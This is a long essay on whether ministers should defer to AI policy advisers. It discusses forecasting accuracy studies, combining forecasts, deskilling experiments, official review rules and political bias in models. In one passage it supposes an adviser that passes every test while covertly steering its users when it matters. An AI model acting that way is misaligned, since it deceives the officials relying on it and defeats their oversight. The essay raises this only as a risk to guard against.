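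Economists know a deeper version of the problem as the Lucas critique. In "Econometric Policy Evaluation" (1976), Robert Lucas objected to using relationships estimated from past data to predict the effects of a new policy. Those relationships depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change them. For instance, past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. If the government then aims for permanently higher inflation, workers and firms will come to expect it and build it into wages, and much of the gain in jobs will disappear. Similarly, shops may respond differently to a food tax cut they expect to last six months than to a permanent one.

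The critique matters for AI advisers because much of their advantage comes from using records of past events. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting firm, attributes this advantage to speed. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take the author a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. That method works less well when the subject is changing fast. Astral Codex Ten notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it then did.

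Human economists learn from the past too, so the Lucas critique is no reason to prefer them. A language model can also reason about what shops and families will expect, which the equations that Lucas criticised could not do. Researchers still need to test how well it does this, but the closest test so far is encouraging.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised experiments, and had them predict the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and the studies' results came out after the models' training data ended. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome normally varies from person to person. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the median error was 0.053 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.082 for guessing the average effect from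 the other papers. The average squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 0.021 for the model, 0.035 for that guess and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also useful. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors.

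Vivalt did not compare the models with people, but argues that where no experiment exists, an AI forecast only has to beat the human guess that the decision-maker would otherwise use. That is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect accuracy, but it doesn't answer the Lucas critique, because an experiment usually changes things for a small group while prices and expectations elsewhere stay the same. Supermarkets won't change their prices because a few hundred families get cheaper food, but they might after a national tax cut. The results are therefore a stronger reason to defer to an AI on how families would respond to a voucher than on how a whole economy would respond to a tax.

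Accuracy also depends on how the official words the question. He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, asked four models about the direction of 40 policy effects that researchers had already established. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 68%. The models' training data probably included many of these findings, so this is not a test of prediction. Averaged over all four models, accuracy was 81% with a plain question and 96% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. It was 69% when the prompt told the model it was an experienced econometrician, and 57% when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect.

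He blames many of the errors on counter-intuitive findings, such as the discovery that more parents collected their children late from daycare when they were fined for it. The models got that case right only 39% of the time. But in the harder format, where models chose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were almost equally accurate on counter-intuitive findings (69%) and obvious ones (68%). The effect of wording is better supported than this explanation.

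### How a non-expert can know who is more accurate

Even if an AI adviser is more accurate than a minister, the minister needs a reason to believe it. The minister can't get one by checking the adviser's economics, because a minister who could do that would have little need for the adviser. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described this difficulty in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), where he considered how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by people who judge expertise, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past records.

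An AI adviser's arguments are weaker evidence than a human adviser's. Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow a debate might still judge the experts by how smoothly they deal with objections. But a language model can smoothly defend almost any claim, including a mistaken one.

Agreement is weak evidence too unless the sources reached their views at least partly independently. Officials sometimes ask a chatbot the same question several times and are reassured when the answers match. He tested this by taking the majority answer from ten attempts. Accuracy rose only from 79.6% to 80.5% because the models mostly repeated the same mistakes. When Vivalt reran the forecasts, the two sets had an average correlation of 97%, but such consistency is very little evidence that the forecasts are right.

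Track records are more promising. Goldman's example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. Most people can't follow the calculation, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. AI forecasters have this kind of record for elections and inflation, and Vivalt's work starts to build one for experiments. A record on the effects of big economic policies is much harder to build, because no one can observe, for example, what unemployment would have been if the central bank had left interest rates alone.

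Ministers have the same problem with human advisers, and it is often worse. A chief economist may have thirty years of experience and no scored forecasts, while an office can test an AI adviser on hundreds of recent questions in an afternoon. If someone does this testing, and chooses the questions and the model version carefully, a minister could have better grounds for trusting the AI than for trusting the economist.

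This also answers part of Altman's worry. The president in his example can't understand ChatGPT-7's reasoning, but people can know that a source is reliable without understanding how it works, as most users of weather forecasts do. Not understanding becomes a serious problem when the source has no track record on similar questions, which is often the case for a president's biggest decisions.

### What a less accurate official can still add

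Even when an adviser is known to be more accurate, an official may do better by combining the adviser's estimate with their own. The combined estimate can be more accurate than the better one alone if the errors in the two partly cancel out, as J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed for economic forecasts in "The Combination of Forecasts" (1969).

As before, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_A$ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the official's and the adviser's errors, and neither estimate leans consistently high or low. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors. If the official gives the adviser's estimate a weight of $w$ and their own a weight of $1-w$, the variance of the combined error, which is its average squared size, is

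$$V = w^2\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_0^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_0\sigma_A$$

and the weight that makes it smallest is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_0^2 - \rho\,\sigma_0\sigma_A}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_A^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_0\sigma_A}$$

Suppose the errors in the official's growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and those in the adviser's have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0, the formula reduces to the earlier one, and the best weight on the adviser's forecast is 0.8. The combined forecast then has an error variance of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, compared with 1 for the adviser alone, so including the official's forecast improves accuracy even though its errors are typically twice as large.

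Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the official has read the same reports that shaped the model's answer. The best weight on the model's estimate becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 2) = 1, so any weight on the official's own estimate makes the forecast worse.

| Weight on the adviser | Error variance, independent errors | Error variance, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (official alone) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
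| 0.4 | 1.60 | 2.08 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 1 (adviser alone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In general, the official's estimate should get some weight only if the correlation between their errors is below $\sigma_A/\sigma_0$, the adviser's typical error divided by the official's. As the adviser becomes more accurate relative to the official, the official's errors must be less correlated with the adviser's for the official's estimate to help. This is roughly what happened in chess, where the human player eventually had no information that the program lacked.

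An official who has something to add can still combine their own judgment with the adviser's badly. If their errors are independent, the official has to give the adviser a weight above 0.6 to do better than copying its answer. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment, people moved only about 0.4 of the way towards advice on average. An official who did that here would have an error variance of 1.6, which is twice the lowest achievable and well above what they would get by deferring completely.

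Officials often have information that a model lacks, for example that the tax office can't change its software before April. An official will usually do better to give the adviser this information and ask again than to average their own estimate with the adviser's. After that, the official has less reason to average in their own estimate.

### Replacing one's own reasons or keeping them

Linda Zagzebski defends something close to full deference in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that if someone has good grounds to think that believing what an authority believes will get them to the truth more often than working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons on the matter, not just be added to them. The idea comes from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. The main argument for it is that someone who departs from the authority whenever their own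 reasons seem strong enough will have a worse track record than someone who always follows, unless they are good at picking when to depart. This is how the official who reviewed an adviser's 100 answers lowered the score from 90 to 86.

In "Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert" (2021), Jennifer Lackey argues that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's is dangerous, because people who do so have little basis for noticing when the authority has become abusive or absurd. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence, sometimes very strong, to weigh along with everything else one knows.

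Zagzebski can reply that the authority replaces only my reasons about the question itself. I keep my reasons for trusting the authority, and I can withdraw my trust if they fail. But the first sign of failure is often an answer that looks wrong. Suppose an AI adviser forecasts that a food tax cut worth 5% of the price will reduce prices by 12%. An official would question that figure because they believe that shops rarely cut prices by more than the tax they save, and nothing in the adviser's past record would prompt that doubt.

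For a minister, the disagreement between Zagzebski and Lackey is smaller in practice than it looks. Zagzebski is right that routine adjustments tend to make a good adviser's estimates worse (the table above shows by how much), but Lackey is also right that officials must still be able to draw on their own reasons. An official can do both by accepting the adviser's figure without adjusting it when it is plausible, and investigating when it isn't. Few people can tell a good adviser's wrong answers from its right ones well enough to gain by overriding it routinely, but many could recognise that an estimate of a 12% fall in prices was wrong.

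### Facts and values in the same recommendation

Deference seems stranger on moral questions. Sarah McGrath discusses why in "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference" (2009). No one objects if someone believes it will rain because a forecaster said so, but it would be odd for a minister to believe that the poorest families should come first only because a reliable source said so, without knowing why. McGrath has also suggested that track records could explain the difference. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have no independent way to check how often an adviser got moral questions right. If so, the minister can't know that the adviser is more accurate, even if it is.

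One reply to McGrath's puzzle is that people often sensibly take moral advice, for instance from a friend who is less angry than they are. Altman told the Federal Reserve conference that AI might help people find inconsistencies and gaps in their moral views. But a minister who is shown an inconsistency can examine it and change their mind because of it. The minister is then consulting the adviser rather than deferring to it, so the puzzle doesn't arise.

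Most policy recommendations contain both facts and values. In an invented example, a government has £400 million to spend. A food tax cut would give £100 million to the poorer half of households and £300 million to the richer half. A cash scheme would give £300 million to the poorer half and lose the rest to administration and error. If a pound counts $k$ times as much for a poorer household as for a richer one, the tax cut is worth $100k + 300$ and the cash scheme is worth $300k$. The cash scheme is better if $k$ is above 1.5.

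An AI adviser may well estimate the £100 million and the £300 million better than anyone in the department. A minister can defer to it on those amounts and still set the value of $k$, which is a political choice. However, an adviser that simply recommends the tax cut has in effect chosen a $k$ below 1.5, probably without saying so. The president in Altman's example follows a recommendation, and so defers on values as well as facts. Human economists also make this choice for the decision-maker when they recommend a policy without stating the weights. In both cases, the remedy is to ask for the amounts and for the value of $k$ at which the advice would change.

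An adviser that forecasts well and discloses its values may still have unsound aims, because a system could answer every test question accurately and steer its users only when it mattered. Lobbyists and ambitious officials also have undisclosed aims, though ministers often know roughly what these people want. A government can stop deferring only if someone in the department can still do the work. A minister can respond by keeping another source of advice in use, which takes some money and time.

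### Why being right does not put an adviser in charge

Even if all five premises hold, David Estlund would deny that the more accurate party should rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that it is a fallacy to infer that someone should be the boss because they are an expert. In his view, political power has to be justifiable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are, even if some people do know better. A perfect forecasting record would not remove that disagreement, because it wouldn't show whose judgement should count on everything else that governments decide.

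When Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said that he used AI for second opinions, critics replied that they "didn't vote for ChatGPT". Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, takes up that complaint in The Washington Times (2025) and argues that important decisions belong with people who are accountable to the public. This is a strong objection to letting an AI system decide. It is weaker against an elected minister who defers to one, since voters chose the minister, and the job includes deciding whose advice to take. Swedes didn't vote for the finance ministry's economists either. According to Kendal's article, Kristersson asked the chatbot what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite, which left much of the decision to him.

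The complaint is stronger when a minister adopts every recommendation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that people who rely on doctors, lawyers and other human advisers can contest the advice and hold someone responsible for it. They warn that reliance on a language model may become total, that its reasoning is opaque and that no professional is liable. This overstates the contrast for governments, because the minister stays responsible wherever the advice comes from. Still, a minister can dismiss a chief economist, and a parliamentary committee can question one in public. To examine an AI adviser, a committee would need the prompts and answers, which governments have been reluctant to release.

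Central banks suggest what legitimate deference might involve. Many legislatures let unelected experts set interest rates through a law that states the goal, limits the experts' powers and provides for hearings. The experts' authority comes from that law, and their skill is only the reason for passing it. A president who privately follows a model's recommendations has no such authorisation, however good the recommendations are.

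Public opinion on the use of AI in public services is still open to change. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human manager or an algorithmic one. The algorithm affected the workers' job satisfaction and performance, but weeks later it had made no difference to their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education. However, sceptics who read expert commentary about benefits such as accuracy and consistency became more supportive, and people who read about risks such as racial bias became less so.

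The experiment concerned the use of AI to carry out policies, and people might react differently to a president who takes AI advice on what the policies should be. A single poll could also settle little, since support in the experiment depended on which commentary people had just read. Estlund's requirement is harder to meet than majority approval, because a government would have to answer the reasonable objections of the people who still disagreed, including those who accept that the adviser is usually right.

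## How advice weakens checking and skill

An official who defers to an accurate adviser still has to notice when it makes a mistake. Advice can make that less likely in two ways. It can make further study seem like wasted effort, even to someone able to do it. And people who leave a task to an AI system for long enough may lose the ability to do it, which researchers call deskilling.

### When checking stops being worth the effort

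Suppose an official has to choose between two policies that look equally good. The right choice is worth 10 to the official and the wrong one is worth 0. A study would reveal which is right, but it would take time and effort that the official values at 3. Guessing is worth 5 on average and studying is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so without advice the official studies and is always right.

Now give the official an adviser that is right 80% of the time. Following it without any study is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which beats 7. The official skips the study, gains 1, and is now wrong one time in five. If the adviser's accuracy is $p$, the official drops the study when

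$$10p > 10 - 3, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.7$$

In general, if a right choice is worth $V$ and the study costs $c$, the threshold is $1 - c/V$.

| Adviser's accuracy | What the official does | Official's accuracy | Value to the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Studies | 100% | 7 |
| 69% | Studies | 100% | 7 |
| 71% | Follows the adviser | 71% | 7.1 |
| 80% | Follows the adviser | 80% | 8 |
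| 95% | Follows the adviser | 95% | 9.5 |

So a slightly more accurate adviser can make an official's decisions much less accurate. When the adviser's accuracy rises from 69% to 71%, the official's accuracy falls from 100% to 71%, and only a perfect adviser would bring it back to 100%.

The official knows exactly how often the adviser is wrong, so automation bias plays no part here. If the right choice is also worth 10 to the public as a whole, skipping the study is the right decision. But the official bears the burden of the study, while most of the harm from an error falls on the public. If the right choice is worth 50 to the public, studying is worth 50 − 3 = 47 and following the adviser only 40. The public would then want the official to study unless the adviser was more than 94% accurate.

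Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this problem with a model of rational inattention, a theory of how people choose how much information to gather. The decision-maker starts with a probability for each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after seeing the advice, and can then gather as much or as little further information as they like. Information that reduces uncertainty more takes more effort to gather. Chen and colleagues judge the final decision only by its quality, ignoring that effort.

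In this model, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible states. It can do so in my example with the two policies, but only because the study in that example is all or nothing.

An official who could study a question a little at a time might keep going until they were 90% sure which of two policies was better. If advice left them only 80% sure, they would keep studying. They would stop if it left them 95% sure, but they would then be more certain than if they had worked alone. In practice, an official can always read one more paper, but a survey or a pilot scheme is closer to all or nothing.

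With three possible states, advice can do harm even when the decision-maker can study in small amounts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. There is a 30% chance that treatment would help a little (worth 1), a 60% chance that it would do harm (−3), and a 10% chance that the patient is severely ill and treatment would help a lot (3). Without advice, the doctor runs some tests and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average. Subtracting 0.244 for the tests leaves 0.120.

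Then the doctor gets an AI system that identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Treatment would harm two in three of the remaining patients, and finding the one in three who would benefit is no longer worth the cost of testing, so the doctor stops testing. The quality of decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, even though the doctor is better off after accounting for the cost of testing.

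The AI system made no mistakes here, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the loss. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits also record how much people search, test and verify after they get advice. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions, so condensing a long analysis into a page can do harm. These results prove that such harm is possible for a perfectly rational person, but they don't show how common it is. AI can also encourage people to study by making it easier. If an AI search tool cut the cost of the official's study from 3 to 1, the official would keep studying unless the adviser was more than 90% accurate.

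### How people perform without the AI

To measure deskilling, researchers need to compare people who have lost an AI tool with similar people who never had one. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this difference the skilling effect. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use. The best studies so far were all done outside government, mostly in classrooms, online panels, software and medicine.

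*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give answers on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set the group three more problems. A control group did all 15 problems without AI. The table shows how both groups did on the final problems of each experiment.

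| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI use | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI use | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not from the AI group, whose members could copy the AI's answers. When a pretest without AI corrected for this, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in problems skipped could have been due to chance. The harm was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about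 the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one.

The AI users probably did worse because they had practised less and were reluctant to work hard once the help was gone, rather than because they had forgotten fractions in ten minutes. They also had little reason to try, since their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

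*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review by Fan (2026), includes some studies that covered longer periods. In one by Barcaui, 120 people studied with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, by Bastani and colleagues, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more, with no detectable harm to exam scores.

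The clearest contrary result comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards (the control group averaged 56.3%). A week later, still without AI, they scored 3.9 points higher and wrote better essays. Students who had the AI write for them submitted better essays at first, but that advantage was gone a week later.

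This experiment resembles the position of a minister with a new brief more closely than the fraction problems do. But the students had a fixed amount of time and knew a test was coming, so many of them used the time they saved to read. A busy official might use it for the next briefing. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of patent lawyers, whose work is more like that of a government office. In that study, an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later unaided work but not junior lawyers'.

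People are poor judges of what they have learned from working with AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. They had no reliable advantage once they played alone, but still rated their own success more highly. Managers can make the same mistake about their staff, because a run of good briefings written with AI is weak evidence of what the writer could do alone. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's results with AI were better than their later results without it.

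The skill of checking may itself decline. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people verified claims with AI over several weeks. The AI helped while they used it, but over the weeks they became less accurate at judging new claims without it immediately afterward.

Evidence on experienced professionals comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI tools highlight possible growths on a screen. A Polish study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and after four centres introduced such a tool. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The objections collected in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) are that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures, such as the number of growths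 found per procedure, did not fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the tool, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool, but neither gained nor lost skill significantly once it was gone. Among experienced doctors, the results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible.

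### When institutions stop training analysts

An institution can lose a skill even if none of its staff do, by failing to train their replacements. Junior officials learn which studies to trust partly by summarising a lot of them, and chatbots now do this kind of work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in software, in which firms hire fewer junior developers and those they hire learn less, so fewer people become good senior developers. It cites payroll data in which employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew. AI may not be the only cause, and nobody has comparable data on policy analysts. But a government like Austria's, which plans to fill only half the posts its retiring staff leave, could face a similar problem.

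According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, the loss of an existing skill is fairly easy to notice and can in principle be reversed by resuming practice. An analyst who never learned to appraise a study has no earlier performance to compare with, and a department where nobody has learned this skill will struggle to teach it.

Deskilling can also reach the point where review introduces more errors than it corrects. If an adviser gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, an experienced reviewer who rejects 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones raises the score to 91.5. A less skilled successor who rejects 30% of the wrong answers and the same 5% of the right ones lowers the score from 90 to 88.5.

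Losing skill also makes study take longer. If this raises the official's effort from 3 to 4, the accuracy at which they stop studying falls from 70% to 60%. They then study less often and get even less practice.

Not every lost skill matters. Few people regret that economists no longer do long calculations by hand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that research on earlier technologies mostly contradicts the fear of deskilling. A government most needs to keep the skills to catch an adviser's mistakes and to do the work itself if it has to stop using the adviser.

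### How to keep judgement in use

One safeguard is for officials to form a view before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in "To Trust or to Think" (2021), along with making people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. As a group, these measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people liked them less. A first view also protects against omissions, because an official who has already listed cash payments as an option will notice if the chatbot leaves them out. But forming that view has to involve some work, since a ten-second guess is no substitute for the study the official would otherwise have done.

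Another safeguard is an adviser that abstains when it is unsure. Suppose the adviser that is right 80% of the time is 95% accurate on 60 questions out of 100 and 57.5% accurate on the other 40. If it answers only the 60, the official follows its advice on those and studies the other 40, getting all of them right. The official then gets 57 + 40 = 97 questions right instead of 80, and the average value to the official, after subtracting the effort of studying, rises from 8 to 8.5. An adviser that accurately stated its confidence on each question would achieve the same result.

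However, abstention may make some people more likely to accept an AI's later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on those. Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skill highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

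Constant advice seems to have tired the self-rated experts. When their first answer was wrong, their acceptance of advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session if the AI always advised, but did not fall if it sometimes abstained. They also reported less mental effort with an AI that abstained. But the AI abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so the experiment did not test an adviser that abstains when it is unsure. Confident officials who became more receptive to a poor adviser would make worse decisions.

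Practice without the tool is the most direct remedy for deskilling. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often for this reason, and a ministry could likewise have analysts write an occasional briefing without AI. Showing people how they use AI may also help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave full answers only on request. Some received regular feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills. This feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of success on a later unaided test by about half. Awarding ten times as many points for solving a problem without the answer had no detectable effect.

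### Official rules on human review

Governments mostly respond to these risks by requiring a person to review what AI produces. Irish departments go further and restrict which documents it may write, according to The Irish Times. The finance department's interim strategy bars AI from generating memos for government, ministers' speeches and answers to parliamentary questions, and allows it only as an aid. The transport department forbids AI drafts of parliamentary answers but permits first drafts of some other documents. Enterprise department staff can use AI for research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", but remain fully responsible for the result. The health department does not allow generative AI without an approved business case.

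Rules about who writes a document don't cover much of the influence AI can have on it. The public expenditure department bars AI text from memos for government but allows AI for initial background research, when a chatbot selects the evidence and the options. An official could write every word of a memo and still take its whole argument from a chatbot. The ban has some value, because writing out an argument is practice and may expose gaps in it.

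Britain's defence ministry is more permissive. Officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation but are responsible for finalising and approving the results, according to a minister's written answer, Pollard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). An earlier answer, Pollard's *Ministry of Defence* (2025), applies the same rule to parliamentary questions. The ministry does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates, according to Thomas's *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (2026). It is stricter about intelligence assessments, which must meet common standards that cover auditability if they include AI analysis, according to Pollard's *Armed Forces* (2025).

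Making officials responsible should encourage them to check, but only if someone is likely to trace an error back to them. Suppose the penalty for a traced error is 30. If the ministry traces one error in three, the expected penalty for an error is 10, and the official stops studying once the adviser is more than 70% accurate. If it traces every error, that threshold rises to 90%. Records of AI use would make errors easier to trace, so a ministry that doesn't keep them weakens the rule that makes officials responsible.

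AlgorithmWatch complains that most official guidance requires a "human in the loop" without defining what that person must do. Someone who skims a document and approves it meets the requirement. Britain's AI Playbook calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages", and German federal guidelines call for human oversight but let each authority decide which steps can use AI. The Swiss centre for AI competence is more specific and requires officials to be able to justify any decision they base on AI results. But officials can easily meet even this requirement on paper by having a chatbot write the justification.

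AlgorithmWatch proposes that officials treat every AI output as a first draft that reflects choices they didn't make, and that they show how they challenged or accepted those choices. It also proposes that organisations record and discuss their experiences together. It has yet to work out how to put these principles into practice, and it acknowledges that documentation can turn into mere paperwork. A department could test whether its reviewers are checking AI drafts by planting a few known errors and counting how many they catch.

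## Political bias in economic and policy advice

Political bias is a systematic lean towards one political side that the evidence does not justify. Planting errors in AI drafts can test whether reviewers catch individual mistakes, but it can't reveal this bias, because each answer may be defensible on its own even if the answers as a whole keep favouring one side. Detecting the bias takes many answers and a standard for what unbiased ones would look like.

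### Four standards for political bias

Researchers test for political bias by comparing a model's answers with published findings, expert consensus or public opinion, or by checking whether the model treats political parties equally. These standards can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a minister asks about a tariff on imported steel, and an AI adviser replies that the tariff would save no jobs in steel towns and that the government should reject it. Suppose also that the best study of an earlier tariff found that it saved steel jobs, most economists oppose such tariffs anyway, 55% of voters want one, and one of the two main parties has promised it.

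| Standard | How the answer compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings | Contradicts the best study on steel jobs | Errs towards free trade |
| Expert consensus | Gives the advice most economists would give | No lean |
| Public opinion | Opposes what most voters want | Leans against the majority |
| Equal treatment | Criticises one party's promise | Depends on how the model handles the other party's promises |

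The claim about jobs is factual, so it can be judged against published findings. The advice to reject the tariff also depends on how much steel towns matter compared with everyone who buys steel, which no study can settle. Equal treatment of the parties is a flawed standard for such advice, because a model can meet it by presenting one party's false claim as favorably as the other party's true one.

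### Accuracy on findings that favour intervention or markets

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test against published findings. The researchers collected 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each recording how one thing affected another. They used four AI models to predict what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect, without giving the models the result. For example, a supporter of free markets would expect a minimum wage increase to reduce employment, while a supporter of intervention would expect employment to hold up.

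The two sides' expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched the interventionist expectation in 507 of these, the market expectation in 371, and neither in the rest. Because AI models classified the findings, two economics professors checked a sample of 126. One accepted 94% of the classifications and the other 98%.

The researchers then gave 20 models a description of each setting and asked whether the effect was positive, negative, insignificant or mixed. Thirteen were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and seven were open models from Meta and Alibaba.

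| Models | Accuracy when the result favoured intervention | Accuracy when it favoured markets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 commercial | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 |
| 7 open | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 |
| All 20 | 70.3% | 59.8% | 10.5 |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the result favoured intervention. The average gap was 20.2 percentage points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade. These figures come from fairly few findings, about 100 in healthcare and 38 in trade.

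When the researchers rephrased the prompt in five ways, the gap stayed between 7 and 10 points for commercial models and between 13 and 15 for open ones. It was still 9.5 points after they matched the two sets of findings for difficulty. Adding a worked example that favoured one side did not reliably remove it.

### Whether the lean reflects the evidence

The models may lean towards intervention because the evidence does. Of the 878 findings that matched one side, 57.7% favoured intervention. When the models took a side, they chose the interventionist answer 59.5% of the time, a difference of 1.8 percentage points.

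A model with no lean beyond the evidence could in fact produce the whole average gap. Suppose it knows the answer to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time because that is how often it is right. Its accuracy would be

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.577 = 70.4\%$$

on findings that favour intervention and

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.423 = 59.6\%$$

on findings that favour markets. The measured averages were 70.3% and 59.8%. This calculation leaves out answers of "insignificant" and "mixed", so the close match is partly luck. But it shows that an accuracy gap alone is weak evidence of bias. Matching the questions for difficulty doesn't help, because the model would still guess in the same way.

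The direction of a model's errors is a better measure. Lee and colleagues subtracted the number of wrong answers that leaned towards markets from the number that leaned towards intervention, then divided by the total number of errors. The guessing model above would score zero, because its errors in the two directions would cancel out. The commercial models averaged 2.3% and the open ones 7.3%, so both groups leaned towards intervention more than the evidence supports, though the commercial models did so only slightly. Alibaba's small model Qwen 3-8B had the largest lean, at 16.9%.

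The newest models in the study look different. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate on findings that favoured markets, and their errors leaned towards markets by 6% to 10%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was still 10.2 points more accurate on findings that favoured intervention, yet its errors were almost balanced, with a lean of 0.8%. A ministry that wanted the most neutral model would choose Gemini 3 Flash if it compared accuracy (82.6% on findings that favoured intervention and 83.0% on those that favoured markets), but GPT-5.2 if it compared errors.

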